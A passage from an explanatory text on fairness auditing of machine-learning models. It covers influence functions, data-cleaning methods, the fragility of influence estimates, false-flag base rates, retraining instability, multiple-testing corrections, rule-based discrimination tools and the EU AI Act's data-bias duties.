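AIM and situation testing examine the label on a training record. Other methods start from a model's unfair predictions and work back to the records that produced them. The direct method is to delete each record in turn, retrain the model and see what changes, but a dataset of 45,000 records would require retraining 45,000 times. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts the influence function, a tool from older statistics, to estimate the effect of each deletion from a single trained model.

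### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the average loss on the training records as small as possible. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. Deleting record z moves the best parameters slightly, which changes the loss on any other input t by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training records. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how quickly the loss on z changes as each parameter changes, and ∇L(t) measures the same for t. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. If it curves sharply, even small parameter changes would noticeably raise the average loss on the other records, so deleting z has little effect.

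Suppose a bank approved three of five applicants, and a model predicts the same chance of approval for everyone. If the loss is half the squared error, the average loss is lowest when that prediction is the average label, 0.6. The Hessian is 1, and each record's gradient is 0.6 minus its label.

1. For a refused applicant, the gradient is 0.6. Deleting that record should raise the model's output by 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12, to 0.72. The true new average is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.
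2. For a new applicant who deserves approval, the gradient is −0.4. The loss on this applicant should change by (1/5) × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.048. The true change is −0.049.

The estimate gets more accurate as the dataset grows. With 500 applicants in the same proportions, deleting one refusal raises the average by 0.0012, and the estimate is correct to within 1%.

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang's estimates for it closely matched the results of deleting records and retraining. Neural networks generally don't meet them. In a small network with about 2,600 parameters, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

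### From unequal pairs to training records

Verma and colleagues use influence to clean a training dataset. Their procedure is:

1. Train a model, then generate random pairs of people who differ in the protected attribute but match in everything else. The number of pairs is 100 times the number of training records.
2. Keep the pairs in which the model gives the two people different results.
3. In each of these pairs, treat the prediction with the lower confidence as the unfair one.
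4. Rank the training records by their average influence on those unfair predictions.
5. Delete the top 1% of records, retrain the model and measure the share of unequal pairs again. Continue until a deletion fails to reduce it, then undo that deletion.

The third step treats the less confident of the two predictions as the unfair one, so it can pick the wrong one when the model is strongly biased. Suppose a model gives a white applicant a 90% chance of approval and a matching black applicant 40%, with a cut-off of 50%. The model is 90% confident in the approval and 60% confident in the refusal, so the refusal counts as unfair. If a more biased model still gives the white applicant 90% but the black applicant only 5%, it is 95% confident in the refusal, so the white applicant's approval counts as unfair instead.

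In the seven-row loan table, the rows rank 2, 7, 3, 1, 4, 6, 5 from most to least influential. The next table shows how well two simple rules fit the bank's decisions after each deletion. One rule approves anyone with an income above 0.6, and the other approves white applicants and refuses black ones.

| Training records | Income rule fits | Race rule fits | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 26% |
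| Without record 2 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.14% |
| Without records 2 and 7 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 16% |

After record 2 is removed, income explains all six remaining decisions and race explains only four, so using race would do little to improve the model's predictions. Deleting record 7, the only remaining approval of a black applicant, makes race a better predictor again.

The ranking describes the model trained on all seven records. It can't show what deleting record 7 would do after record 2 has been deleted, because removing record 2 changes the effects of the remaining records. It is also a poor ranking of bias, because some record would come first even if every decision in the table were fair. Records 3 and 1, ranked third and fourth, are loans to high-income white applicants that a fair bank might also have made.

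### Results on real datasets

Verma and colleagues ran eight experiments on six datasets, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. For most methods, they trained small neural networks with 240 settings, which varied the layer size, the number of records processed at a time and the data order. The table averages results across the eight experiments, using the network with the fewest unequal pairs from each. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

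| Method | Unequal pairs | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.7% | 81% | 21 |
| Protected attribute dropped | 0% | 85% | 13 |
| Zemel and colleagues' method | 0.018% | 72% | 3.7 |
| Influential records deleted | 0% | 87% | 13 |

Deleting records removed every unequal pair, but dropping the protected attribute always does the same in this test. Both methods left an average gap of 13 points. On COMPAS, with reoffending as the label, the gap was 26 points after dropping race and 25 after deleting records.

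There was also little to remove in four of the eight experiments, where the best ordinary network already had fewer than 0.05% unequal pairs. The two experiments on Adult, one for sex and one for race, account for four-fifths of the 4.7% average.

In a second set of experiments, the numerical features of a pair could also differ by up to 10%. Dropping the protected attribute then left 1.2% of pairs unequal on average, while deleting records left 0.65%. The unequal pairs that remained after dropping the attribute must come from the numerical differences, which can put two people on opposite sides of a cut-off, because a model can't use an attribute it isn't given. Deletion's lower average therefore doesn't show that it better prevents the model from using the attribute. On Adult, dropping the attribute left less than 0.003% of pairs unequal, compared with more than 0.6% for deletion.

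### Accuracy without the awkward cases

Deleting records also appeared to make the models more accurate, but Verma and colleagues measured accuracy only after removing from the test data every record their method had flagged in any of the 240 runs.

In the loan table, a model trained without record 2 could learn to approve everyone with an income above 0.6. Tested on all seven records, it would approve applicant 2, whom the bank refused, and score 6 out of 7. If record 2 were also removed from the test, it would score 6 out of 6. If the refusal was unfair, the higher score is the right one. If the bank refused applicant 2 because of missed payments, the model made a real mistake that the smaller test leaves out.

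Verma and colleagues argue that a bank wants a model that agrees with its fair decisions, so a test that includes unfair ones would penalise a good model. They used the same cleaned test data for every method. They note that a model's own deletions don't affect its test data, because the flags used to clean that data come from other runs. Despite these precautions, the evaluation is circular because it assumes that the method has correctly flagged the unfair records, which is what the experiment needed to show.

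The results on COMPAS suggest that the cleaning removed more than unfair labels. The most accurate model trained after deletion predicted reoffending with 100% accuracy, compared with 77% for the best ordinary model. Ten attributes are very unlikely to predict rearrest perfectly. The cleaning probably also removed many defendants whose outcomes didn't follow the usual pattern, and a defendant unexpectedly not being rearrested isn't evidence of a biased label.

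Also reporting accuracy on the untouched test data would show how much of the improvement depends on the cleaning. A stronger test would use records that people had identified as unfair without using the method.

### Altering a record instead of deleting it

Yao and Liu, in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate how a model's unfairness would change if a training record had a different label, belonged to a different group or had different features. The score for a record z is

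−∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(z) − ∇L(z′))

where F is a measure of unfairness, such as the gap in favourable predictions between men and women, and z′ is the altered record. A high score means that replacing z with z′ should narrow the gap.

A record's label can be changed on its own, but changing the group is harder because a woman's other features might also have been different if she had been a man. Yao and Liu train a generator to turn one group's records into realistic records from the other group, an idea they take from FlipTest. They then use the original model to predict a label for the new features. Because that model was trained on the data under suspicion, it can pass on its bias. For example, if it predicts refusals for people with features common among women, then turning an approved man's record into a woman's may add another refused woman to the training data.

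Yao and Liu measure unfairness between groups rather than between similar people. If a model reproduces the decisions of the bank that approves purple applicants by lottery and green applicants by savings, the gap in approval rates is zero, so their method would have nothing to correct, even though 42 of 100 matched pairs get different results. *IFFair* (2025) also works at group level. It adds up each training record's influence on everyone in a group and uses the totals to give some records more weight in training than others.

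To test whether their scores could find wrong labels, Yao and Liu flipped labels in Adult at rates that depended on the person's group, which widened the gap. Records with high scores were much more likely to have flipped labels than randomly chosen records. Random choice is a weak baseline, as it was in AIM's removal test. If one group has most of the errors, a method that flags anyone in that group will also beat it.

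On COMPAS, Yao and Liu found a largely linear relationship between the estimated and observed changes in unfairness. Replacing the highest-scoring records and retraining also made models fairer on three group measures. This is useful for reducing the gap, but it doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, because relabelling a woman who was correctly listed as a low earner can also narrow the gap.

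### Influence estimates in neural networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether influence estimates rank training records correctly. They compared the estimated ranking with the one they got by deleting records and training the network further. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

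In a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network's layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The next table lists results for image classifiers trained with weight decay, ordered from smaller to larger networks. Each correlation covers the 40 training images estimated to have the most influence on the test image that the network got most wrong.

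| Network | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million images, the correlation was below 0.15. Accuracy also varied between predictions. In the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, so an auditor could get a much more accurate explanation for one person's refusal than for another's.

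Verma and colleagues' networks were small, with 16 to 32 units in one layer and 8 to 12 in the other, but still within the size range where accuracy fell on the iris data. Averaging influence over many predictions may cancel some of the errors. They also retrain after every deletion, so they can measure whether the share of unequal pairs fell. A poor ranking would make them delete more records than necessary, but it wouldn't invalidate that measurement. A claim that one record caused the unfairness depends much more on the ranking.

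Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give a more favourable interpretation. They attribute most of the mismatch in neural networks to three differences between influence estimates and retraining:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a quite different network, while influence describes small changes to the existing one.
- The calculation usually includes a correction that keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
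- Developers often stop training early. Retraining can therefore change a network simply by training it for longer, which has nothing to do with the deleted record.

They found that influence is a good estimate of what would happen if the network forgot one record while keeping its other predictions much the same. Influence can therefore help find the records that the current model depends on. It's less useful to a bank that plans to delete records and train a new model.

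Retraining isn't a perfect standard either. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the records are random. Suppose that of ten models trained on identical data, six approve an applicant and four refuse her. If one of the six is retrained without a certain record and then refuses her, the deletion may have had no effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore estimate how a deletion changes the distribution of possible results. Some records can change that distribution a great deal without changing its average.

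### Changing labels until a prediction changes

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) starts with one person's prediction and looks for a few training labels that would change it if they were different. It ranks the training records by how much each label affects the prediction, which it estimates with a simple linear model. It ranks them again by how similarly the network responds to the record and to the person, counting the units that are on for both or off for both. It then averages the two rankings, flips the labels of the top records, retrains the network and checks whether the prediction changes.

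An auditor can restrict the search to suspicious labels, such as those of people in the same protected group who got the same result. The auditor can also restrict the search to people whose prediction stays the same when their protected attribute is flipped, to look for unfairness that flipping would miss.

On three small datasets, Kim and colleagues tried flipping each eligible label in turn. Flipping a single label changed the prediction for 3 of 10 people in a salary dataset, 24 of 121 in a student dataset and 38 of 182 in German Credit. Their method found 61 of these 65 cases without trying every label. On four larger datasets, where it could flip up to 0.1% of the labels, it changed the predictions for 9% to 22% of people. Choosing labels at random changed the predictions for no more than 7.5%.

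Kim and colleagues describe such results as evidence of potentially unfair predictions. The results show that a prediction would be unreliable if certain labels were wrong, but not that the labels are wrong, because flipping a correct label can change a prediction just as easily. For example, if a model refuses a woman a loan, the search might find the training record of a similar woman who was refused, and show that changing her label to "approved" would lead the model to approve the first woman. Someone would still have to find out whether the bank should have approved the second woman.

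Influence functions could have ranked the labels instead, but on the student dataset they took roughly 1 to 70 hours per person, depending on the version, which Kim and colleagues considered too slow for their experiments. Their method took about four seconds per person, including retraining.

### Harmful records and unfair decisions

A training record can cause unfair predictions even when the outcome it records was fair. Koh and Liang built an example with a model that predicted which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using data on 20,000 patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the four remaining children had been. A model trained on the remaining data wrongly predicted readmission for many other children.

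For one of these errors, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. All four records were accurate, and nobody had treated the children badly. The problem was which records had been selected, so the remedy would be to restore the missing children's records.

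An unfair decision can also have almost no effect on a model. Suppose 1,000 women with nearly identical finances applied to a bank for loans. The bank approved 950 and had good reasons for 49 of the 50 refusals, but a prejudiced loan officer refused the other woman because of her sex. A model that predicts the average result for these women gives each of them a 95.0% chance of approval. Without the unfair refusal, the chance would be 95.1%, and the model would still predict approval for all of them. The woman has a strong complaint against the bank, but an influence ranking gives no reason to investigate her case.

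Influence can also be low when discrimination is widespread. In logistic regression, a record's influence is proportional, all else equal, to the probability that the model gives to the opposite of its label. Suppose a bank refuses nearly every woman and the model learns to predict these refusals with 95% confidence. Each refusal's influence is then multiplied by 0.05. At a bank that normally approves women, the model might give an isolated refusal only a 10% chance, so the multiplier would be 0.90, or 18 times as large. The consistent refusals may have a large effect together, but deleting any one of them changes little. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of whole groups of records, because their formula assumes that the model changes only slightly.

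Most tests of whether influence can find bad labels use isolated errors, which suit the method better. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a dataset of emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the most influential emails first found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking in random order. They proposed this as a way to choose which records a person should inspect.

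Even isolated errors can be hard to find in a larger model. After their success with handwritten digits, Jørgensen and colleagues took a set of chest X-rays and changed 20% of the positive labels for a lung condition to negative. The changed labels tended to have higher influence than the correct ones, but the two groups overlapped much more than they had with the digits. For the one misclassified X-ray they examined in detail, only three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. Some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts, which can make an image harmful even if its label is correct.

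Records of unfair decisions are often the ones that harm a model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that systematically biased labels for a disadvantaged group consistently made models less fair, while having few records from that group had no clear effect if the labels were sound. Even when label bias was fairly weak, leaving the group out of the training data could be better for its members than including them. A bank that left the group out might get a fairer model, but it should keep the original records, because the people it refused may need them as evidence.

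## How far a flag can be trusted, and what it says about the whole system

Any of these tests can flag someone who was treated fairly. How often that happens depends on the test, how common discrimination is among the cases, which features the data contain, how stable the model is, and how many people the auditor checks.

### Base rates

In the cases that Yu and colleagues checked by hand, the attribute flip caught 72.5% of the discriminatory ones and wrongly flagged 20.4% of the others. Suppose an auditor applies a test with those error rates to 1,000 inputs, 100 of which are discriminatory.

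1. The test flags 72.5 of the 100 discriminatory inputs, on average.
2. It also flags 900 × 0.204 = 183.6 of the other 900.
3. That makes 256.1 flags in total, and 72.5 ÷ 256.1 = 28% of them are right.

If 300 of 1,000 inputs are discriminatory, the test correctly flags 217.5 of them and wrongly flags 142.8 of the other 700, so 60% of the flags are right. The table adds two more cases. The mix in the last row is close to the one in Yu and colleagues' sample, judging by their published rates.

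| Truly discriminatory | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are right | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 202 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 73 | 184 | 28% | 4% |
| 30% | 218 | 143 | 60% | 13% |
| 51% | 370 | 100 | 79% | 26% |

The error rates are uncertain. If 49 of the 100 hand-checked cases were not discriminatory, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from 11% to 34%. If one input in ten is discriminatory, between 19% and 41% of flags would then be correct.

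The rates also don't apply to every system. A test that flags 20.4% of harmless inputs and 72.5% of discriminatory ones must flag at least a fifth of any large set of inputs. But when Huang and colleagues flipped race in real records from Adult, no more than 2.5% of decisions changed in any of 12 networks. The false-alarm rate for those networks must have been much lower, perhaps because changing race creates impossible records less often than changing "male" to "female" while leaving "husband" in place.

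An auditor who trusts the rates can use them to estimate how common discrimination is. If b is the share of inputs that are truly discriminatory, the share the test flags should be 0.725b + 0.204(1 − b). If the test flags 25% of inputs, b is (0.25 − 0.204) ÷ 0.521, or about 9%.

Running a second test on the flagged cases can help. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. If one input in ten is discriminatory, 58% of the inputs that both tests flag are truly discriminatory, compared with 28% of those the first test flags. However, requiring both tests to flag an input means missing 47 of every 100 discriminatory inputs. If both tests make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same incomplete data, the second adds nothing.

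### Missing and tainted features

Suppose an employer adds each applicant's written test score to their interview score and makes an offer to anyone with a total of at least 130. The dataset contains the test scores and the decisions, but not the interview scores.

| Applicant | Test score | Interview score (not recorded) | Total | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70 | 50 | 120 | No |
| Man A | 70 | 65 | 135 | Yes |
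| Man B | 71 | 62 | 133 | Yes |
| Man C | 69 | 66 | 135 | Yes |
| Man D | 70 | 55 | 125 | No |

Three of the four similar men got offers, so a method that compares the woman with them may well flag her. But the employer would also have refused a man with her scores. Collecting more records won't prevent such flags if women did worse in the interviews on average, perhaps because more of the men had paid for coaching. It will only make the difference between the groups more statistically significant.

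Now suppose the woman's answers deserved 65, and the interviewer took off 15 points because of her sex. In that case the flag is right. But if the employer adds interview scores to the dataset, the flag will probably disappear, because her closest comparators will be men who scored about 70 on the test and 50 in the interview, and the employer refused them too.

| Why she scored 50 | Interview score missing from the data | Interview score in the data |
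|---|---|---|
| Her answers were weak | False flag | No flag, correctly |
| The interviewer penalised her sex | Correct flag | No flag, wrongly |

Her record is the same in both rows, so nobody can tell from it which explanation is true. The employer could find out by asking people who don't know the applicants' sex to score transcripts of the interviews. Counterfactual situation testing could add the 15 points back, but only if the experts who built the causal model already believed that interviewers marked women down.

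A missing feature can't distort an attribute flip in the same way, because the auditor can give the model every feature it uses. But it can distort what the model learns. Suppose that interviewers scored everyone fairly and that, among applicants with 70 on the written test, 60% of the men and 40% of the women got offers. A model that receives only test scores and sex, and predicts the more likely result, will predict an offer for every man with 70 and for no woman with 70. An attribute flip will flag all of them, correctly showing that the model's predictions depend on sex, but it would be wrong to conclude that the employer had discriminated.

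### Retraining

Retraining a model on slightly different data may change its predictions for some people. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regression models on different random samples of the COMPAS training data. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split about evenly over another. If a court used one of these models, the second defendant's prediction would depend on which model the court picked.

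Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, B₀ is the number of models that predict one result, and B₁ is the number that predict the other. With 101 models, a unanimous prediction scores 1, a split of 82 to 19 scores 0.69, and a split of 51 to 50 scores about 0.5.

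They then trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees. On COMPAS, about half of the people in the test data scored below 0.7, which means that at least 19 models gave a different prediction from the majority. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, which means that the models split almost evenly. Predictions on Adult were more consistent. Most people scored above 0.9, so at most five models differed from the majority. Predictions on Adult were less consistent for men than for women.

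Each of Cooper and colleagues' resamples typically leaves out more than a third of the original records. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, studied the much smaller change of adding or removing one person's record. They found that this can change the prediction for someone else in deep neural networks trained on real data, including networks that performed well on new data. Kim and colleagues found that a single label can matter too.

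One remedy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* proves that it also limits this kind of instability. Methods that make a model robust to small changes in its inputs are less dependable. Black and Fredrikson tested two, and they had opposite effects on leave-one-out unfairness.

Retraining can make a flag disappear even if the model's bias stays the same. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score above zero and trains five models on slightly different data. In each of them, being male adds 0.4 to the score.

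| Model | Woman's score | Her score as a man | Flagged by an attribute flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | No |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.10 | No |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |

Three of the five models produce a flag, but all of them penalise the woman equally for her sex. That stable penalty is much better evidence about the lender's data and training method than any single flag. Conversely, if sex helped women in some models and men in others, each model could produce many flags even if the training data had no consistent bias.

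If the lender used model 1, the other models don't weaken the woman's complaint, because model 1 refused her and would have approved her if she had been a man. Retraining matters when someone uses her flag to draw conclusions about the lender's past decisions or its next model.

Cooper and colleagues suggest combining many models and withholding a prediction when the models disagree too much, which also improved accuracy. Once they accounted for arbitrary predictions, most of the standard datasets showed only small differences between groups' error rates, even without a fairness method. Some published fairness improvements may therefore have fixed a problem caused by relying on a single unstable model.

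Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of possible values for each weight, so repeated draws from these ranges give several predictions for one person. Disagreement between the draws points to a lack of data and should shrink with more records. The other reason is noise in the outcomes, which more records won't remove. In artificial examples, they show that a model can have equal prediction or error rates for two groups while being less certain about one of them, or be equally certain about both while those rates differ. If an auditor's flags fall mostly on people for whom the draws disagree, collecting more records of similar people may be a better first step than alleging discrimination.

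### Testing thousands of people at once

A bank that treated 10,000 women fairly and tested every one of them at the 5% significance level should expect about 500 false flags.

If the bank had discriminated against 200 of the 10,000 women, a test that catches 80% of such cases would correctly flag 160 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 women. Only about a quarter of the flags would be right, even though each one was statistically significant.

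The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false flag to 5% at most, but it misses strong cases. Suppose the bank refused 13 of the 15 women most similar to an applicant and only 1 of the 15 most similar men. In an exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large is about 0.000011, which is above the corrected level, so the applicant would not be flagged.

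The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false flags but limits their expected share. The auditor ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest. Each one's limit is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the share of false flags the auditor will accept. The auditor flags the last case whose probability is no larger than its limit, along with every case ranked before it. For example, if the auditor accepts 10% false flags, the limit for the 200th of 10,000 cases is 200 ÷ 10,000 × 0.10 = 0.002. If the 200th probability is 0.0019 and no later one meets its limit, the auditor flags 200 cases and should expect up to about 20 of those flags to be false.

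The procedure's guarantee doesn't cover every way tests can depend on each other. In situation testing, similar women share many of the same neighbours, so one unusual group of men can produce dozens of false flags at once. Neither correction helps with errors that don't come from chance, such as the poor matches in the loan simulation, which a larger k probably made worse.

If a fixed model has no randomness and its output changes when an auditor flips a person's sex in the input, the flip caused the change. This result needs no correction for the number of inputs the auditor tried. But it is little evidence of how the model treats men and women overall.

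An auditor can study that with a single test of the whole model. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* measures the smallest change to the data that would make a model fair by a chosen group measure. Suppose a model predicts students' grades from hours of study, each hour adds two points, and the average prediction is four points higher for men than for women. If there are equal numbers of men and women, adding an hour to every woman's record and subtracting an hour from every man's would close the gap. The auditor then calculates whether chance could explain a change that large. On real student records, this method found statistically significant differences between the sexes in several models, but it doesn't identify which students were disadvantaged.

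### Discrimination clusters

Search tools can find hundreds of thousands of discriminatory inputs, more than any developer could read, so Akash and colleagues rank them by severity. For each input, they try different combinations of its protected attributes and count how many clearly different predictions the model makes. They count by dividing the probabilities from 0 to 1 into 20 bands of width 0.05. An input has a discrimination cluster of size k if its predictions fall into k bands.

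The table shows two invented people. Each has ten versions that differ only in sex and race.

| | Predicted chance of a high income | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.48 for five versions, 0.52 for the other five | 2 |
| Person B | 0.12, 0.13, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.58, 0.59, 0.61, 0.72, 0.74 | 5 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, an attribute flip flags both people. The number of bands their scores fall into shows that sex and race matter much more for person B. This count is a rough measure, since 0.59 and 0.61 fall into different bands even though they are closer together than 0.31 and 0.34, which share one.

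Akash and colleagues' tool, HyFair, works in four steps:

1. Like PyFair, it compares two copies of a neural network with a solver, which looks for the largest possible difference between their outputs. If the solver proves that no difference exceeds 0.05, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, HyFair starts from the input the solver found and searches for inputs with more bands. It sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck.
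3. It creates 5,000 variations of the worst inputs and trains a decision tree to separate the 5% with the most bands from the rest.
4. It keeps a rule from the tree only if inputs that break the rule have far fewer bands.

The largest clusters had 17 to 20 bands in the 12 networks trained on Adult, and 6 to 9 bands in six trained on Bank Marketing. In one of the Adult networks, HyFair found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs per run, but only about four had the maximum of 19 bands, so a developer could examine those first.

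The rule for that network covered people who worked 39 to 64 hours a week, were not married to a civilian and had capital gains of no more than 11,000, with further conditions on employer and country of origin. Inputs that fitted the rules averaged 11.7 bands, compared with 2.5 for inputs altered to break them.

A large cluster doesn't necessarily indicate a serious injustice. *Fairness Invariants*, which tests the same set of networks, lists age, sex and race as protected attributes for Adult, and only age for Bank Marketing. If Akash and colleagues used the same lists, some of the bands come from age. A model that predicts different incomes for people aged 20 and 50 in the same job may simply be accurate.

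The solver's proofs also need checking. Akash and colleagues report that two of the Bank Marketing networks have no discriminatory inputs, but in their own comparison Fairify, the older solver-based tool, found an average of 0.6 such inputs in one of these networks and 8.4 in the other. Either one tool was wrong or the two did not test for exactly the same thing.

The researchers then used the rules to block predictions for inputs likely to belong to large clusters. In the network with 2,245 discriminatory inputs, a new search then found 955. The number fell from 2,988 to 13 in one Bank Marketing network but rose from 1,927 to 2,316 in one Adult network. Retraining on the discriminatory inputs was riskier. In the worst case, it raised the number of discriminatory inputs from 2,072 to 3,089, and those with the maximum number of bands from 9 to 1,255.

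### Rules that describe where flags occur

*Fairness Invariants* looks for rules that cover as many discriminatory inputs as possible, not just the most severe ones. Its tool, Remi, changes the protected attribute in each record and checks whether the decision stays the same. It then trains a decision tree to predict which records get a different decision. Each branch that leads mostly to such records becomes a rule.

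In one test, a short program predicted reoffending for 6,908 people from the COMPAS data. Changing a person's recorded sex changed the prediction for 206 of them. Remi found that these were exactly the people aged 20 or under with at most three prior offences. This description matches the program's code, which treats young men and women differently. A developer can act on the description much more easily than on a list of 206 people.

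Rules can be much longer when a decision tree can't easily express the cause. Another program generally makes a job offer if an applicant's years of experience minus their college's rank is more than −5. For one ethnic group, the simulation adds 5 to the college rank. An applicant from outside that group with 12 years of experience and a college ranked 16 scores −4 and gets an offer. The counterfactual applicant, who is in the group, has a college ranked 21, scores −9 and does not get an offer.

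For nearly everyone outside the group, the decision changes if the original score is above −5 but no higher than 0. This short rule combines two features, but each branch of the tree tests one feature at a time. Remi therefore needed 97 rules to cover 98% of the 2,250 discriminatory cases, and the best single rule covered only 13%.

Remi can also use its rules as guardrails, which withhold the program's decision and refer the case to a person. In the hiring program, guardrails cut discriminatory cases from 2,250 to 2, but they also withheld the decision in 2,670 cases where ethnicity made no difference.

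*Fairness Invariants* reports that Remi precisely identified the cause in five of six short programs (83%). The sixth program makes its decisions partly at random. Changing age changed its result for 3,286 of 6,908 people (48%), but some of those results might have changed even if age had stayed the same. Running the program repeatedly on the unchanged records would show how many, as repeated runs do for language models.

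The explanations were more complex for neural networks. Remi typically produced 430 to 500 rules per network trained on Adult, averaging 14 to 18 conditions each. Together, the rules for a network covered 41% to 84% of the discriminatory inputs that the search tool ExpGA had found. Some single rules were still useful. In one network, a rule with only two conditions covered 58% of those inputs.

The next table shows what happened when Remi added guardrails to one of these networks, using discriminatory inputs from three search tools.

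| Search tool | Discriminatory inputs before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 4,111 | 43% |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 4,234 | 84% |
| Latent Imitator | 38,049 | 4,294 | 89% |

A little over 4,000 discriminatory inputs remained each time, so the percentage mostly depends on how many the search tool first found. With Themis, the guardrails stopped 3,062 discriminatory predictions and 1,323 harmless ones, so about 70% of the cases referred to a person were discriminatory. Retraining the network on the inputs from Themis, instead of using guardrails, raised the number of discriminatory inputs from 7,173 to 7,571.

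Unlike a list of flagged cases, rules like these let an auditor count how many real customers fit each one and check whether it still holds in new data or after retraining. A rule that still holds is unlikely to be due to chance.

But false flags can also follow a pattern. If flipping the sex attribute creates female "husbands", a decision tree may produce a rule about husbands that holds in every new sample. An unrecorded interview score could also produce false flags for women from colleges that offer no interview coaching. Reading the rule can help, because the word "husband" in a rule about sex is a good reason to check whether the flipped records make sense.

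Remi's rules also cover only the regions the search reached. *Fairness Invariants* describes the tool as an aid to auditing, not a proof that a system is fair. If the search finds no discriminatory inputs, Remi cannot learn any rules, but the model may still be unfair.

### Practice and EU law

The one detailed study of practitioners, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025), shows little sign of these methods. It draws on interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. The interviewees worked on four projects: sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition.

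The teams improvised most of their testing. They tried to collect data from people of different ethnicities and genders, checked whether the data were balanced, and repeatedly adjusted the model after user feedback. They measured accuracy, precision and recall, and sometimes compared results across groups of users. One interviewee warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from specialist testers.

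One team came closest to an attribute flip in its image testing, where it changed people's shirts, positions and hand features. The researchers don't report that anyone used situation testing, a consistency score or influence. Interviewees blamed a lack of time, suitable data, tools and expertise, and one said that pressure for quick results had kept the team from investigating bias in depth.

This is weak evidence about banks or employers, because all 22 people worked for the same company and none of the four projects involved decisions about loans or jobs. But it does suggest that methods that need an agreed causal model or a carefully justified similarity measure will be hard to introduce where teams struggle to find time for simpler checks.

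The law may give some companies a stronger reason to check their data for discrimination. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems, including most systems for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article doesn't prescribe a similarity measure, an acceptable error rate or a test for single records. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems. The wording and dates now in force may therefore differ from those given here.
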